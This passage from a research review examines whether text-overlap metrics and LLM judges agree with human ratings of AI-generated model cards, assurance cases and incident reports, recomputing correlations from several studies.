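They also ran a human evaluation, which makes it possible to test the label. They sampled 50 AI models and gave two annotators eight cards for each, seven generated by CardGen and one written by a person. The annotators weren't told who or what had written each card. They ranked the eight cards on five criteria. For accuracy, they judged how many of the template's questions each card answered consistently with the model's paper and code documentation. A card's score was 9 minus its rank, so the best card received 8 and the worst 1. These scores show how the cards compared with each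 other, not how many errors they contained. An accuracy score of 6.56 means an average rank of 2.44 out of eight.

The table compares the published ROUGE-L and accuracy scores of the seven language models. The ranks leave out the human-written cards, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Rank | Accuracy | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 15.98 | 1 | 3.61 | 5 | 16 |
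| Llama 2 7B | 14.08 | 2 | 1.84 | 7 | 25 |
| GPT-4 | 13.27 | 3 | 6.04 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.16 | 4 | 4.51 | 3 | 1 |
| Vicuna 13B | 13.12 | 5 | 3.11 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 13.04 | 6 | 6.56 | 1 | 25 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.70 | 7 | 3.67 | 4 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 78. Spearman's coefficient for n systems without ties is then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 78}{7 \times 48} \approx -0.39$$

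This calculation is original to this report. Llama 2 7B came second on "factual consistency", although annotators found its cards the least accurate, and Claude 3 Opus came sixth, although they found its cards the most accurate.

The coefficient doesn't establish that accurate models tend to have low ROUGE-L scores. With only seven systems, it isn't statistically significant unless it is beyond about 0.79 in either direction, and leaving out Llama 2 7B changes it to −0.14. The bottom five ROUGE-L scores are within 0.6 points of one another, so their order could easily change with other data. Liu and colleagues also caution against comparing the two kinds of score directly, because the annotators judged whole cards while the automatic metrics scored single answers. A safer conclusion is that ROUGE-L would not have helped someone find the accurate models among these seven.

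Length may explain much of the ROUGE-L ranking. The paper gives average card lengths for four of the models. Cards from the two Llama models averaged about 6,200 and 5,500 words, compared with about 4,000 for GPT-3.5 and 4,100 for Mistral. The Llama models also had the highest ROUGE-L scores. When scores are this low, extra text can raise F1 just by matching more common words.

ROUGE-L also compared each model's answer with a different text, the passages that the model itself had helped to select. A model that retrieved passages about the wrong experiment and followed them closely could score well, although the annotators, who had the paper itself, would mark the answer wrong. Printing the retrieved passages unchanged would earn a perfect score. The researchers tried this as a baseline, and GPT-3.5 judged CardGen's answers easier to understand than the printed passages in 94% to 98% of comparisons.

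The same rank calculation gives −0.07 for BERTScore and 0.68 for a model that judges whether the passages imply the answer. GPT-4 also rated the faithfulness of answers to five of the questions, and its averages correlate with the accuracy ranking at 0.79. Seven systems are too few to rank these metrics reliably, and GPT-4 gave its own answers the highest average. Still, both methods that test whether the passages support the answer matched the accuracy ranking better here than the two that measure similarity.

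In their abstract, Liu and colleagues credit the generated cards with "enhanced completeness, objectivity, and faithfulness". The annotators ranked the human-written cards last for completeness and objectivity, but first for accuracy, with a score of 6.66. The researchers acknowledge that all the language models invented some facts and links, and conclude that human evaluation is indispensable.

### A similarity of 0.9

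More recent work on model cards reports embedding similarity, which compares texts as vectors. For *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) first built better references. They chose 48 detailed cards from the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face and had a language model sort each card's contents into a standard template. They also broke each original card into separate facts, with a median of 69 per card. One of the researchers then checked the sorted cards against these facts by hand, restoring missing facts and removing invented ones.

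The checking found errors that would look natural in a finished card. In 15 of the 48 cards, the language model had invented or misinterpreted something about the intended users, usually by adding groups that the original didn't mention. In 10 cards, it had filled the ethical considerations section with the template's description of what belongs there, so the section would look complete to someone skimming it but contained nothing about the model being documented.

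The researchers used the corrected cards as references to test a generator called MCGenie. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an AI model's accompanying files and paper, but not its existing card, and asks for a new card with a citation for every statement. The average similarity between the generated cards and the references was about 0.9, which the researchers interpret as strong retention of information.

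Another experiment in the same study undermines that interpretation. For the 26 models that had a paper, the researchers regenerated the cards without it and compared the two versions. The median similarity was 0.91, as high as between MCGenie's cards and the references, even though the new cards had lost much of their most important content. Of the 26 new cards, 23 had no test results, compared with 20 of 48 when all the files were available. The section on ethical considerations was empty in 18, compared with 15 of 48, and none said how to cite the model.

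The researchers apply a much stricter standard in the experiment without papers, where they treat only scores of 0.97 or more as a sign that no information was lost. They chose 0.97 because it was the sorted cards' median similarity across repeated runs. By that standard, a score of 0.9 would indicate substantial differences from the human-written cards.

Scores for individual sections have a similar problem, because some of the highest came from sections with almost no content. For example, the section on decision thresholds was empty in 45 of the 48 references and in 33 of the generated cards. Sections like this averaged 0.88 to 0.91. Averages were lower (0.76 to 0.80) for the section on why the data was chosen and for those on caveats and recommendations, where a user would look for warnings.

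Toma and colleagues recognised that similar text can still contain false statements, so they also tested correctness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each section against the files of the model it described, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. The three models judged 26 of the 48 cards (54%) correct throughout. The other 22 each had one to three incorrect sections out of about 34, with an average of 1.4.

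A similarity of 0.9 is compatible with only 54% of cards being fully correct, because most of the content was right and one error hardly changes the vector for a long document. About 60% of the errors were details that did not match the cited source, such as the size of a dataset or a training setting. One card cited the paper for the speech-recognition model Whisper large-v3 and stated that the model takes audio split into 80 frequency channels, but the model's configuration file gives 128. A developer who followed the card would give the model audio in the wrong format.

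The 54% is an estimate by language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cards and was also on the jury, and the researchers did not check by hand which of the reported errors were real. A few verdicts came about because the jury never received the relevant files. The true share of correct cards could be higher or lower than 54%.

### Language models as judges of model cards

Other researchers have replaced overlap scores for this task with ratings from language models. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) compares its generator with a single-prompt method, CardGen and cards prepared by people. Two language models rated the cards from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, relevance, accuracy, consistency and usefulness. Two groups of three master's students then rated a sample of 50 model cards and 50 data cards, the equivalent for datasets. The table gives the average ratings for data cards across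 the five qualities.

| Raters | Cards prepared by people | Cards by AdaQE-CG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.31 | 4.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.31 | 4.48 |
| First group of students | 3.59 | 3.34 |
| Second group of students | 3.70 | 2.74 |

Both language models rated the generated data cards above the human-prepared ones on all five qualities, while both groups of students did the reverse. The students also ranked the human-prepared model cards first on every quality. The abstract's claim that the system "surpasses human-authored data cards" is true only of the ratings by language models.

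One reason to trust the students more is that their two groups agreed moderately on faithfulness, with a Spearman correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.22 for the two language models. Across all five qualities, the correlations between the language models ranged from 0.12 to 0.33. Another reason is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had also written the generated cards, so it was partly judging its own work. Stronger judges might do better than these small, inexpensive models, but replacing ROUGE-L with an LLM judge did not remove the need to check the metric against human judgement.

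The researchers in this study still used text similarity to test whether the annotators preparing the reference cards agreed with each other. They counted two entries as consistent if their BERTScore was above 0.8. The wrong answer about mBART scored 0.795. The two studies may have used different versions of BERTScore, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a threshold near 0.8 could easily pass two entries that name different datasets. The annotators also worked from the same machine-generated draft cards, which would make their wording similar whether or not they had checked the facts.

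Faithfulness is especially important for AdaQE-CG because the system can fill fields that the source documents leave empty with content adapted from the cards of similar models. In a published example, it supplied a model's licence this way. The information may be correct, but it is an extrinsic hallucination in the sense used earlier, since nothing in the model's own documents supports it. The system marks such entries, so readers can see which ones to check. The licence entry would raise a similarity score if the reference named the same licence, which is likely for a common one.

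### Safety cases written from a pattern

Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, and one for an air traffic control system had more than 500 and referred to 400 other documents. Engineers therefore often start from a pattern, a template based on earlier successful cases, and replace its placeholders with details of their own system. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could fill in these patterns.

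The cases use a notation that arranges an argument as a tree. The main claim, for example that a system is acceptably secure, is at the top. Narrower claims and the strategies that connect them are below it, and the evidence is at the bottom. Other elements give the context, assumptions and reasons for certain steps. A typical claim in a pattern is "{System} satisfies the asset protection requirements".

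The researchers compared cases written by GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo with published ones for four systems: ACAS Xu, which helps drones avoid collisions; BlueROV2, an underwater robot; a pump that delivers pain medication; and instant-messaging software. They ran each test five times and reported medians. When the prompt only named the system and asked for a case, BLEU was between 0 and 0.03. When the prompt included the pattern, BLEU reached 0.76 for ACAS Xu, 0.62 for BlueROV2, 0.32 for the pump and 0.30 for the messaging software. With a different worked example in the prompt, the score for ACAS Xu rose to 0.81.

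The published case came from the same pattern that the researchers put in the prompt, so the generated case would share a great deal with it even if the model contributed nothing. The large improvement in these figures therefore may not mean that the models became better at arguing for safety or security.

### What the blank pattern would score

The researchers did not score the unfilled pattern, but they printed the one for ACAS Xu, so readers can estimate its score. Twelve of the pattern's 22 elements contain no placeholder. By this reference's count, the pattern has 146 words, and 13 of them stand for something the engineer must fill in. The other 133 words (91%) are fixed.

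Suppose the finished case keeps all the fixed wording. Replacing "System" with "ACAS Xu" and adding two short claims, to reach the 24 elements of the published case, would make it about 170 words long. Counting runs of words within each element, the blank pattern would then have a score of

$$\text{BLEU} = e^{\,1-170/146}\left(\frac{133}{146}\cdot\frac{110}{124}\cdot\frac{87}{102}\cdot\frac{67}{80}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.85 \times 0.87 \approx 0.74$$

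If the finished case had 200 words, the score would be about 0.60. This estimate depends on how closely the published case follows the pattern and on how the program handles labels and layout. Even so, a blank form could plausibly score almost as high as the best result in the main experiments.

Odu and colleagues came close to testing this in one of those experiments, where they gave the models the pattern and the rules for reading it, but no facts about the system and no worked example. The scores for ACAS Xu were still 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for GPT-4 Turbo. Adding facts raised GPT-4o's score to 0.72 but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's to 0.41. BLEU therefore does not consistently indicate whether a model has used information about the system, which is the part of the job that requires an engineer.

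The reference for ACAS Xu also depends on the pattern. Its original authors had published only part of the finished case, so Odu and colleagues completed four more elements by writing "ACAS Xu" in place of "System". They acknowledge this as a possible source of error. A model that makes the same substitution will always match those elements.

For BlueROV2, two models got similar BLEU scores for very different arguments. The published case has 24 elements. In the experiment with the fullest instructions, GPT-4o produced a case with 42 and GPT-4 Turbo one with 18, while their median BLEU scores were 0.54 and 0.58. The pattern allows "one or more" claims of a certain type, and the published case has three, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote only one. The BlueROV2 case is meant to show that engineers have identified the hazards and reduced the risk from each, so a missing branch of the argument could mean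 a hazard that nobody has addressed.

GPT-4o wrote all three claims, but it also added supporting arguments to two that the human authors had deliberately left undeveloped. In this notation, leaving a claim undeveloped shows reviewers that its argument is unfinished. Filling the gap is useful if the evidence exists, but dangerous otherwise. In either case, BLEU counts the additions as words that are not in the reference.

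### Whether the generated cases are reliable

The paper concludes that giving the models the right kinds of knowledge "helps achieve reliable and effective" assurance cases. Its best support for this is a set of ratings by two of its authors, both experienced in system assurance. They rated the 40 cases from the most successful experiment on a scale from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable), based on whether the cases were coherent and whether elements missing from the published version could sensibly have belonged there. The two raters agreed well, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.69.

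| System | Model | BLEU | Average expert rating (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | GPT-4o | 0.76 | 2.0 |
| ACAS Xu | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| BlueROV2 | GPT-4o | 0.57 | 2.8 |
| BlueROV2 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.62 | 3.0 |
| Medication pump | GPT-4o | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Medication pump | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 | 3.3 |
| Messaging software | GPT-4o | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| Messaging software | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.21 | 3.6 |

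Across the eight rows, higher BLEU scores went with better expert ratings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. In three of the four within-system comparisons, the model with the higher BLEU score was also the one the experts preferred. This is the most favourable evidence in these studies for using an overlap score on a safety document.

Much of the correlation probably comes from differences between the four systems. The ACAS Xu pattern was the easiest to complete, so both models followed it closely and produced sensible cases. The pump's pattern was harder, with 21 placeholders and some ambiguous instructions. Pooling easy and hard tasks can inflate a correlation, as it can with news articles. Three correct choices out of four would also happen fairly often by chance.

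In any case, the ratings are too low to justify the word "reliable". GPT-4o averaged 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo 3.05, where 3 means moderately reasonable. The scores were nearly identical from run to run, but a model can produce the same weak argument every time. The raters also didn't test whether the cited evidence existed or supported the claims. Odu and colleagues recommend using the models only for first drafts that experts then correct, which fits their results better than "reliable" does.

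The metric name "exact match" can also mislead readers. The paper reports values of up to 0.81 for BlueROV2, but the researchers computed them with FuzzyWuzzy, a program that measures how similar two strings of characters are. A claim with one wrong word would still receive most of the credit, so a value of 0.81 does not mean that 81% of the elements were identical to the published ones.

### Reviewing the argument

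Human reviewers assess aspects of a safety case that an overlap score cannot measure. Yu and colleagues describe a standard review process with four stages. Reviewers first work out what the argument is, then check that it follows the notation, then check that it is expressed fully enough to understand, and finally criticise it and try to defeat it. A high BLEU score against a case from the same pattern may be some evidence that a draft would pass the notation check, since the pattern already has the right structure.

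The last stage depends on facts about the system. One assumption in the ACAS Xu pattern is "All relevant threats have been identified". It contains no placeholder, so it can appear word for word in every case that uses the pattern and match the reference perfectly whether or not it is true. A reviewer would test it by looking for a threat the engineers had missed. Such a threat would be what specialists call a defeater, a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it.

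People do not always review safety cases carefully. When a case runs to several hundred pages, the argument can be so hard to find that reviewers concentrate on presentation instead. They also tend to know less about the system than its developers, who may leave important assumptions unexplained. A second reader that could work through the entire document would therefore be useful.

Yu and colleagues tested four language models as reviewers: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and prompted the models with these rules to review cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They assessed the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. Most of the models reviewed relatively well, with DeepSeek-R1 doing best, followed by GPT-4.1.

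The models found some real problems, but they also invented others, and some of their comments were too generic to help the developers. The researchers conclude that human reviewers are still needed. All four models are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to a current model's. To test a newer model, researchers could remove a hazard or a piece of evidence from a sound safety case and see whether the model's review identifies what is missing.

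## Incident reports: scores against the people who handled the events

Developers write a safety case to argue that a system will not cause harm. If it does anyway, someone has to write an incident report, and others will use that report to repair the system and prevent a repeat. The report must therefore be right about the cause, the order of events and the figures. It must also make clear how certain each statement is, and who reported it and when. One sentence can contain all of this, as in a constructed example:

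> At 14:05 the operator reported that valve B had probably failed before pressure reached 40 bar.

Replacing "B" with "C" blames the wrong valve. Other one-word changes could reverse the sequence ("after" for "before"), misstate the pressure, turn a suspicion into a certainty ("definitely" for "probably"), or give the wrong time or informant. Each change alone leaves 15 of the 16 words matching in order, so ROUGE-L is 0.94. With all six errors, the score is still 0.63.

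Researchers can ask people who handled an incident, and know what happened, to judge generated text about it. The fullest published comparison of such judgements with text-overlap scores comes from Microsoft, where engineers deal with thousands of cloud service faults every day.

### Root causes at Microsoft

*Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) used 44,340 incidents from 1,759 Microsoft services. Each model received only the title and description entered when the incident began, and had to name the root cause or suggest a mitigation step (an action to restore the service). The reference was the cause or action that the engineers eventually recorded. The description often doesn't contain the cause, so the task is closer to prediction than to summarising, and the study tests whether a text is correct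 rather than faithful to its source.

The researchers trained six models on past incidents. RoBERTa and CodeBERT are small, with 125 million parameters each. The other four were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with up to 175 billion parameters, all now obsolete. The researchers then contacted the owners of 50 recent incidents (the engineers who had resolved them) and interviewed the 25 who replied. The owners rated each suggestion from 1 to 5 for how helpful and relevant it was compared with the real cause or action. The overlap scores in the table are on the 100-point scale and refer to each model's first suggestion.

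| Model | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Distinct answers | Owners' correctness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Root causes (2,621 incidents)* | | | | |
| RoBERTa | 4.21 | 12.83 | 160 | 1.56 |
| CodeBERT | 3.38 | 10.17 | 437 | 1.72 |
| Curie | 3.40 | 9.04 | 2,612 | 2.40 |
| Codex | 3.44 | 8.98 | 2,614 | 2.40 |
| Davinci | 3.34 | 8.53 | 2,587 | 2.88 |
| Code-davinci-002 | 4.24 | 11.43 | 2,614 | 2.56 |
| *Mitigation steps (1,780 incidents)* | | | | |
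| RoBERTa | 4.44 | 7.10 | 4 | 1.60 |
| CodeBERT | 6.02 | 4.40 | 2 | 1.52 |
| Curie | 5.47 | 8.03 | 1,669 | 2.28 |
| Codex | 5.53 | 8.15 | 1,743 | 2.28 |
| Davinci | 5.54 | 8.10 | 1,731 | 3.04 |
| Code-davinci-002 | 6.76 | 10.22 | 1,696 | 3.16 |

For root causes, RoBERTa had the highest ROUGE-L score and almost the highest BLEU score, but the owners gave it the lowest rating. They rated Davinci highest, though it had the lowest score on both overlap measures.

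RoBERTa gave only 160 different answers to 2,621 incidents, or one for about every 16 incidents. CodeBERT covered 1,780 incidents with two suggested actions. Typical outputs from these two models were "the issue is self-mitigated" and "fix deployed to all regions", and most of the owners complained that such suggestions were generic. The repetition helped the models' overlap scores because a sentence like "There is a bug in the code" shares a few words with many references. Exact matches with repeated references don't explain the effect, since the researchers had removed duplicate causes from the data. Three metrics designed to compare meaning were no better at detecting the generic answers. BERTScore, for example, was 85.4 for RoBERTa's root causes and 83.1 for Davinci's.

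### Why a vague answer can score well

A simple model shows when vagueness pays. Suppose every recorded cause has m words, of which s are stock words that all the records share, such as "the issue was caused by a", and the rest are specific to one incident. An answer made only of the stock words has a ROUGE-L F1 of 2s/(m + s) for every incident. An answer of full length that also names a specific cause scores 1 if the cause is right and s/m if it is wrong. If p is the probability that it is right, naming a cause raises the average score only if

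$$p + (1-p)\,\frac{s}{m} > \frac{2s}{m+s}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{s}{m+s}$$

With four stock words out of ten, the threshold is 4/14, or 29%. A model whose guesses are right 25% of the time would therefore get a higher average score by never guessing, although an on-call engineer would probably still want its suggestions. Real records share fewer words, which lowers the threshold. But the models in the Microsoft study had little information, so their guesses were probably wrong most of the time.

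Smoothing probably also raised the BLEU scores of CodeBERT's two mitigation answers. The study used a smoothed sentence-level BLEU, and the recorded actions averaged 12 tokens (words or parts of words). As with short code summaries, smoothing can add several points to the score of a text that short even when it shares no phrases with the reference. CodeBERT ranked second for mitigation steps on BLEU but last on ROUGE-L, which has no smoothing.

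### One answer against the best of five

The contrast between RoBERTa and Davinci is weaker evidence against BLEU than it seems. For each GPT model, the owners saw five suggestions, picked the most relevant one, if any, and rated only that. RoBERTa and CodeBERT gave only one answer each. Davinci's rating of 2.88 is therefore for the suggestion the owners picked, while its BLEU score of 3.34 is for its first suggestion.

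Ahmed and colleagues also report each model's highest BLEU score among its first five suggestions, which matches the choice the owners had. Davinci's score for root causes then rises to 5.94, well above RoBERTa's 4.21, and all four GPT models rank above both small ones, as they did in the owners' ratings. Across the six models, the Spearman correlation between BLEU and the owners' ratings changes from −0.23 to 0.58. Both correlations are uncertain because there are only six models, and nobody knows how the owners would have rated Davinci's first suggestion alone. Davinci still has the lowest BLEU score of the GPT models for root causes, although the owners rated it highest.

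The GPT models selected words partly at random, to produce varied suggestions, while the small models selected the most probable words. This probably explains some of the difference in both overlap and variety.

Other comparisons in the study support the overlap scores. Code-davinci-002 had the best BLEU score on both tasks, and the owners rated it second for root causes and first for mitigation steps. For first suggestions, ROUGE-L ranked the six models on mitigation in almost the same order as the owners did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, but the correlation for root causes was −0.64. Because the correlation differed this much between two tasks with the same models, company and raters, the metric needs to be validated again for each new use.

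Using the interview data, the researchers calculated Pearson correlations between three overlap scores and the owners' ratings of correctness and readability. The coefficients ranged from −0.42 to 0.62. If each coefficient is based on about 25 incidents, one in 20 would fall beyond 0.40 in either direction by chance alone, so much of this range could be noise. Ahmed and colleagues say they need more cases before drawing a firm conclusion. They still consider the scores useful for comparing models under different settings, but not for judging how well a model performs.

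Two examples in the paper show that ROUGE-L can score a correct answer below an unsupported one. In the first, a customer had sent so much data that the system crashed. The model correctly identified oversized payloads as the cause, but its wording differed from the engineers' and its answer has a ROUGE-L F1 of only 0.24 against their account. In the second, the engineers had written "DB team mitigated the upstream issue in the West US region". The model wrote "DB team mitigated the issue by restarting the service", which scores 0.60. The engineers' note does not mention a restart, and the model had no information about what the team would do. A restart might be worth trying as a suggestion, but in an incident report the sentence would describe an invented event.

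Overlap scores can also agree with incident owners' ratings. In *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024), GPT-4 was given examples of similar past incidents and beat a version of GPT-3 trained on 20,000 past incidents. Its ROUGE-L score was 38% higher, and incident owners rated its correctness 43.5% higher, though on only 28 incidents. Both were large GPT models, so neither is likely to have relied on a few stock sentences the way RoBERTa did.

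Microsoft was also using language models to summarise outages by 2023 (Jin and Zhang, *Assess and Summarize*, 2023), so the quality of such text already mattered in practice. One owner in the earlier study worried that a wrong suggestion would make an investigation take longer.

### Invented facts and admissions of ignorance

Roy, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*, list two common ways a bad answer can raise its similarity scores: restating the incident report, and being highly generic, as in "there was a transient network issue". They therefore read a sample of answers from three systems and sorted them by hand. All three used GPT-4 and could consult past incidents. The baseline answered directly, the second reasoned step by step first, and the third was an agent that could decide what to look up. The ROUGE-L scores are for 500 incidents,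 and the other figures are for 97 that two of the researchers labelled.

| System | ROUGE-L | Correct cause | Contains invented facts | Wrong, but admits lack of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20.3 | 39% | 40% | 11% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 19.9 | 39% | 12% | 20% |
| Agent | 17.4 | 35% | 4% | 40% |

ROUGE-L ranked the systems reasonably well by how often they found the cause. But the baseline, which had the highest ROUGE-L score, invented facts ten times as often as the agent, which had the lowest. Some invented facts appeared alongside a correct cause. For example, the baseline might name the right fault but falsely add that engineers had resolved it by restarting a cluster.

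The agent scored low partly because it tended to admit when the evidence was thin, and such an admission shares few words with a recorded cause. The researchers counted these answers as incorrect, which is fair for a test of diagnosis. In an incident report, though, "cause not yet known" is often the right thing to write, and a confident invention could send the repair team to the wrong place. A score based on overlap with the final diagnosis can't reward admitting uncertainty over inventing a cause.

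### Disaster reports that look complete

Humanitarian organisations issue dated situation reports during a disaster so that aid workers know what people need, what others are already doing, and where the gaps are. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compares 121 of these reports with 261 that two versions of the language model DeepSeek V4 wrote about the same five disasters. The models' only source was Twitter posts, up to 400 for each day.

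To decide what a report should contain, Kumar had a language model label the kinds of information in 56 professional reports on Cyclone Idai, which struck in 2019. Kumar then reduced the result to 15 categories. They include casualties, displacement, disease, damage, funding, access problems, and two that concern the report itself: how current its data are, and where each statement came from. An LLM judge marked each category as present (1), partly present (0.5) or absent (0) in every report. A report's completeness is the average,

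$$C = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{z=1}^{15} s_z$$

where s<sub>z</sub> is the mark for category z. If the judge gave no usable mark for a category, the average leaves it out.

For Cyclone Idai, the best combination of model and prompt averaged 0.827 for completeness, and the professional reports averaged 0.821. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.85), and three other judges scored the professional reports higher. The professional reports' average is also too low, because the judges saw only the first 20,000 characters of each report and more than half of the Idai reports were longer. When Kumar had 12 long reports from three of the disasters judged again in full, their average rose by 0.056, about nine times the 0.006 difference for Idai. It is still fair to say that the best machine reports covered roughly the same topics as the professional ones.

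Kumar extracted the numbers from each machine report and from the same day's official reports and all its posts, then counted exact matches for the three disasters with the most official reports.

| Disaster | Official figures that the machine report reproduced | The same, for casualties only | Official figures found in the posts | Machine figures found in the posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone Idai | 11.0% | 33.0% | 14.3% | 85.4% |
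| Hurricane Irma | 5.4% | 52.1% | 14.3% | 90.1% |
| Hurricane Maria | 8.9% | 12.5% | 19.6% | 85.8% |

The machine reports took most of their numbers from the posts, and a manual check confirmed 24 of 25 such matches, so in that sense they were largely faithful to their source. But the posts did not contain most of the official record, so no model could have reproduced it from them. The figures in the fourth column probably make the posts look more complete than they were, since only four of 25 matches checked by hand were real. In the other 21, the same number referred to something else. Such coincidences could also inflate the share of official figures that the machine reports reproduced, while differently written numbers could lower it, so the range of 5 to 11% is approximate.

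Machine reports also stated their own date, issuing organisation and update number less often than professional reports did, in all five disasters and according to every judge. Social media posts have no issuing organisation, so a model that reads only posts can't supply one. This matters because a death toll without a date or source is hard to use while the toll is still rising.

Kumar then tested whether common metrics could identify the more complete machine reports, comparing each with professional reports from the same or the nearest period. ROUGE-L did not correlate significantly with completeness in any of the three disasters, and the sign of the correlation varied between them. BERTScore correlated negatively with completeness in all three, between −0.43 and −0.47. Ratings of general quality from 1 to 10 by an LLM judge had a correlation with completeness of 0.25 for Idai and negative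 correlations for both hurricanes, but none of these was significant after correction for the number of tests.

Length explains part of the BERTScore result. In the Idai data, longer reports were more complete but had lower BERTScores. Adjusting for length weakens the correlation from −0.43 to −0.25, which is still in the wrong direction. This matters for a competition that ranks systems for writing situation reports by the average of BERTScore and BLEURT. Kumar did not test BLEURT or the competition's own references, so the competition's ranking may be better than these results suggest.

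Kumar, the study's only author, approved the categories and was the only person to check the judges' marks. On 100 items from the Idai reports, Kumar agreed with the main judge 91% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80). For the two hurricanes, the metric comparison relies on a different judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, whose kappa on machine reports was only 0.47, so the correlations for Irma and Maria are less certain than the one for Idai. Professional reports mark unconfirmed figures, but the 15 categories leave this out because the labelling had scattered it across several small groups.

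More fundamentally, completeness measures only whether a report covers a topic, so a report with the wrong death toll still gets full marks for casualties. The weak ROUGE-L correlations therefore show that ROUGE-L is a poor guide to coverage in these reports, but they don't show whether it is related to the accuracy of the figures. The counts of matching numbers are better evidence of accuracy, and they don't depend on a judge.

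### Checking the cause and the timeline

Two studies from 2026 score cause and sequence separately instead of relying on text overlap. *SLS-BENCH* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tests whether models can summarise the logs of a failing computer system. The researchers started from 90 public reports of real outages. For each report, a language model worked out a detailed description of the system and the failure. The researchers used this description to generate a log, averaging 56,000 entries, and a reference summary.

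Two LLM judges compare a model's summary with the reference on seven points. One is the diagnosis, meaning the chain of faults from the root cause onwards. Two concern the timeline: whether the phases of the incident have the right order and times, and whether the summary describes how the system changed from one phase to the next. Two more are whether the cited evidence supports the conclusions and whether the summary expresses doubt where the reference does. The last two are the description of the system and the format of the report.

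The best model tested, GPT-5.4, scored 0.73 overall. With separate marks for each part, the strongest models came close to full marks for diagnosis but typically levelled off between 0.7 and 0.8 for the progression of events and for supporting evidence. A single overlap score would have hidden this difference. An engineer could trust such a summary more on what broke than on how the failure unfolded, though models released since may have narrowed the gap.

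The researchers also tested whether the judges could separate wording from meaning. Language models rewrote each reference summary twice, once with the same meaning in new words and once with a different meaning in nearly the same words. Overlap here is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined.

| Rewritten summary | Overlap with the original | Judges' average score |
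|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, new wording | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Different meaning, similar wording | 0.87 | 0.17 |

The false summaries had higher overlap scores on average, but the judges clearly preferred the true ones. This is strong evidence that these judges respond to meaning, but weaker evidence that they would catch a single wrong time or figure, because the false summaries changed the substance of the whole account. The researchers inspected only ten summaries of each kind by hand.

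The judges never see the logs, so, as with ROUGE, a correct summary loses marks if the reference is wrong. Iakovlev and colleagues had one person grade 25 summaries against the logs. That person ranked the five models in the same order as the judges but gave the best one 0.95, compared with the judges' 0.63, partly because the person's instructions were more lenient.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) could check causes more directly in *GALA*. They used two test systems, an online shop and a ticket-booking service, with 90 faults that researchers had deliberately caused in each. Because the true causes were known, a program could check whether a diagnostic system named the faulty component. GALA+, the paper's own system, ranked the right component first in 74% of cases for the shop and 73% for the booking service.

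For the written reports, they built a checklist of yes-or-no questions with eight engineers who keep such systems running. The questions cover whether each step of the explanation cites evidence, whether the recommended actions are practical, whether the report gives exact names and figures, and whether it moves logically from symptoms to evidence to cause. The last quality concerns the order of the explanation rather than the order of events, so the checklist tests chronology less directly than *SLS-BENCH* does. Three engineers also rated 540 reports from 1 to 5 on the same four qualities.

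| Author of the report | ROUGE-L | Engineers' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| *Online shop* | | |
| BARO with a language model | 0.13 | 2.4 |
| Flow-of-Action | 0.11 | 2.6 |
| GALA+ | 0.13 | 4.4 |
| *Ticket booking* | | |
| BARO with a language model | 0.17 | 2.4 |
| Flow-of-Action | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| GALA+ | 0.13 | 4.2 |

ROUGE-L did not distinguish the best reports from the worst for the shop, and for the booking service it favoured the system the engineers rated lowest. METEOR, another overlap score, ranked GALA+ first on both. Part of the gap in the engineers' ratings comes from differences in what the reports were meant to include. Flow-of-Action writes no recommendations, so it scored close to the minimum for practicality, but that score has little to do with whether its diagnosis was right.

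The automated checklist scores agreed well with the engineers' ratings overall, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92. They were least dependable on evidence, the quality closest to faithfulness. When scoring evidence in GALA+'s reports on the shop, one LLM judge gave an average of 1.8 out of 5 and another gave 5.0, while the engineers gave 4.2. The two judges apparently differed because the first credited only word-for-word quotations from the logs and the second accepted paraphrases. A checklist for security analysts' reports, in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), produced detailed feedback but was worse than experts at identifying the most serious problems.

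### Incidents involving AI systems

A search of research preprints found no study that evaluates AI-written summaries of AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The search did not cover news or company publications, so unpublished or less formal evaluations may exist.

The closest studies test whether language models can sort such incidents into categories. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), Claude 3.5 Haiku decided which entries in an incident database matched a given topic. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, the model agreed with human raters at an average kappa of 0.69, while the raters agreed with one another at 0.56. For incidents with chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. The paper describes this comparison as a sanity check because the model was run once per topic and there were at most six pairs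 of raters to compare.

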